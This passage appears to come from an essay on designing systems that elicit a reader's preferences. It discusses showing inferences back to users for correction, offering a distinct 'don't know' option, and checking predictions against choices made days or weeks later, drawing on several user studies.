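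Next, the elicitor should read its conclusions back and invite corrections. Balepur and colleagues' system shows each inference about the user next to the passages that support it, and the user can edit it or switch it off. Agreement is weaker evidence than a correction, because people readily accept a plausible description of themselves and may check less after answering questions. Specific predictions are harder to accept without thinking. A reader may simply agree with "You like serious writing", but "I would leave out this cartoon about Wimbledon" might prompt them to mention their daughter. Examples also expose misunderstandings that repeated questions can't. If the reader uses "serious" to mean well researched and the elicitor takes it to mean solemn, the reader's answers will be consistent but the elicitor will still misunderstand them.

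People also need a way to say "I don't know". Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research in which adding this option dramatically changed the pattern of answers, which suggests that many people would otherwise have made up an answer. The option should be separate from "no preference", since a reader who is happy with either article has told the elicitor something useful. After a "don't know", the elicitor should leave its belief roughly as it was and try a concrete example. Some people will use the option to avoid thinking, so if many people choose it, the questions are probably too hard.

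Finally, the designer should repeat the held-out test on choices that people make days or weeks after the interview. The site should still offer some articles picked at random, because readers can't show a taste for articles they never see. Suppose the elicitor predicts 78% of these choices correctly, always guessing the most common answer would get 70%, and the ceiling estimated from the repeated questions is 90%. The elicitor has gained 8 of the 20 percentage points available above the guessing baseline.

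Later choices also need interpretation. In *PRISM-X*, the model that people said they preferred matched the one they talked to first, or wrote most to, only 30% to 39% of the time. A click may show curiosity more than enjoyment, so it helps to ask afterwards whether the article was worth reading. When choices contradict what someone said, the measurement may be wrong. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, people's stated priorities were almost unrelated to how they rated responses when researchers measured the responses' qualities using features of the text. The relation became positive when the researchers used other participants' impressions instead. If the tennis reader asks for well-researched articles and then skips the ones with the most footnotes, footnotes may be a poor measure of what the reader means by well-researched.
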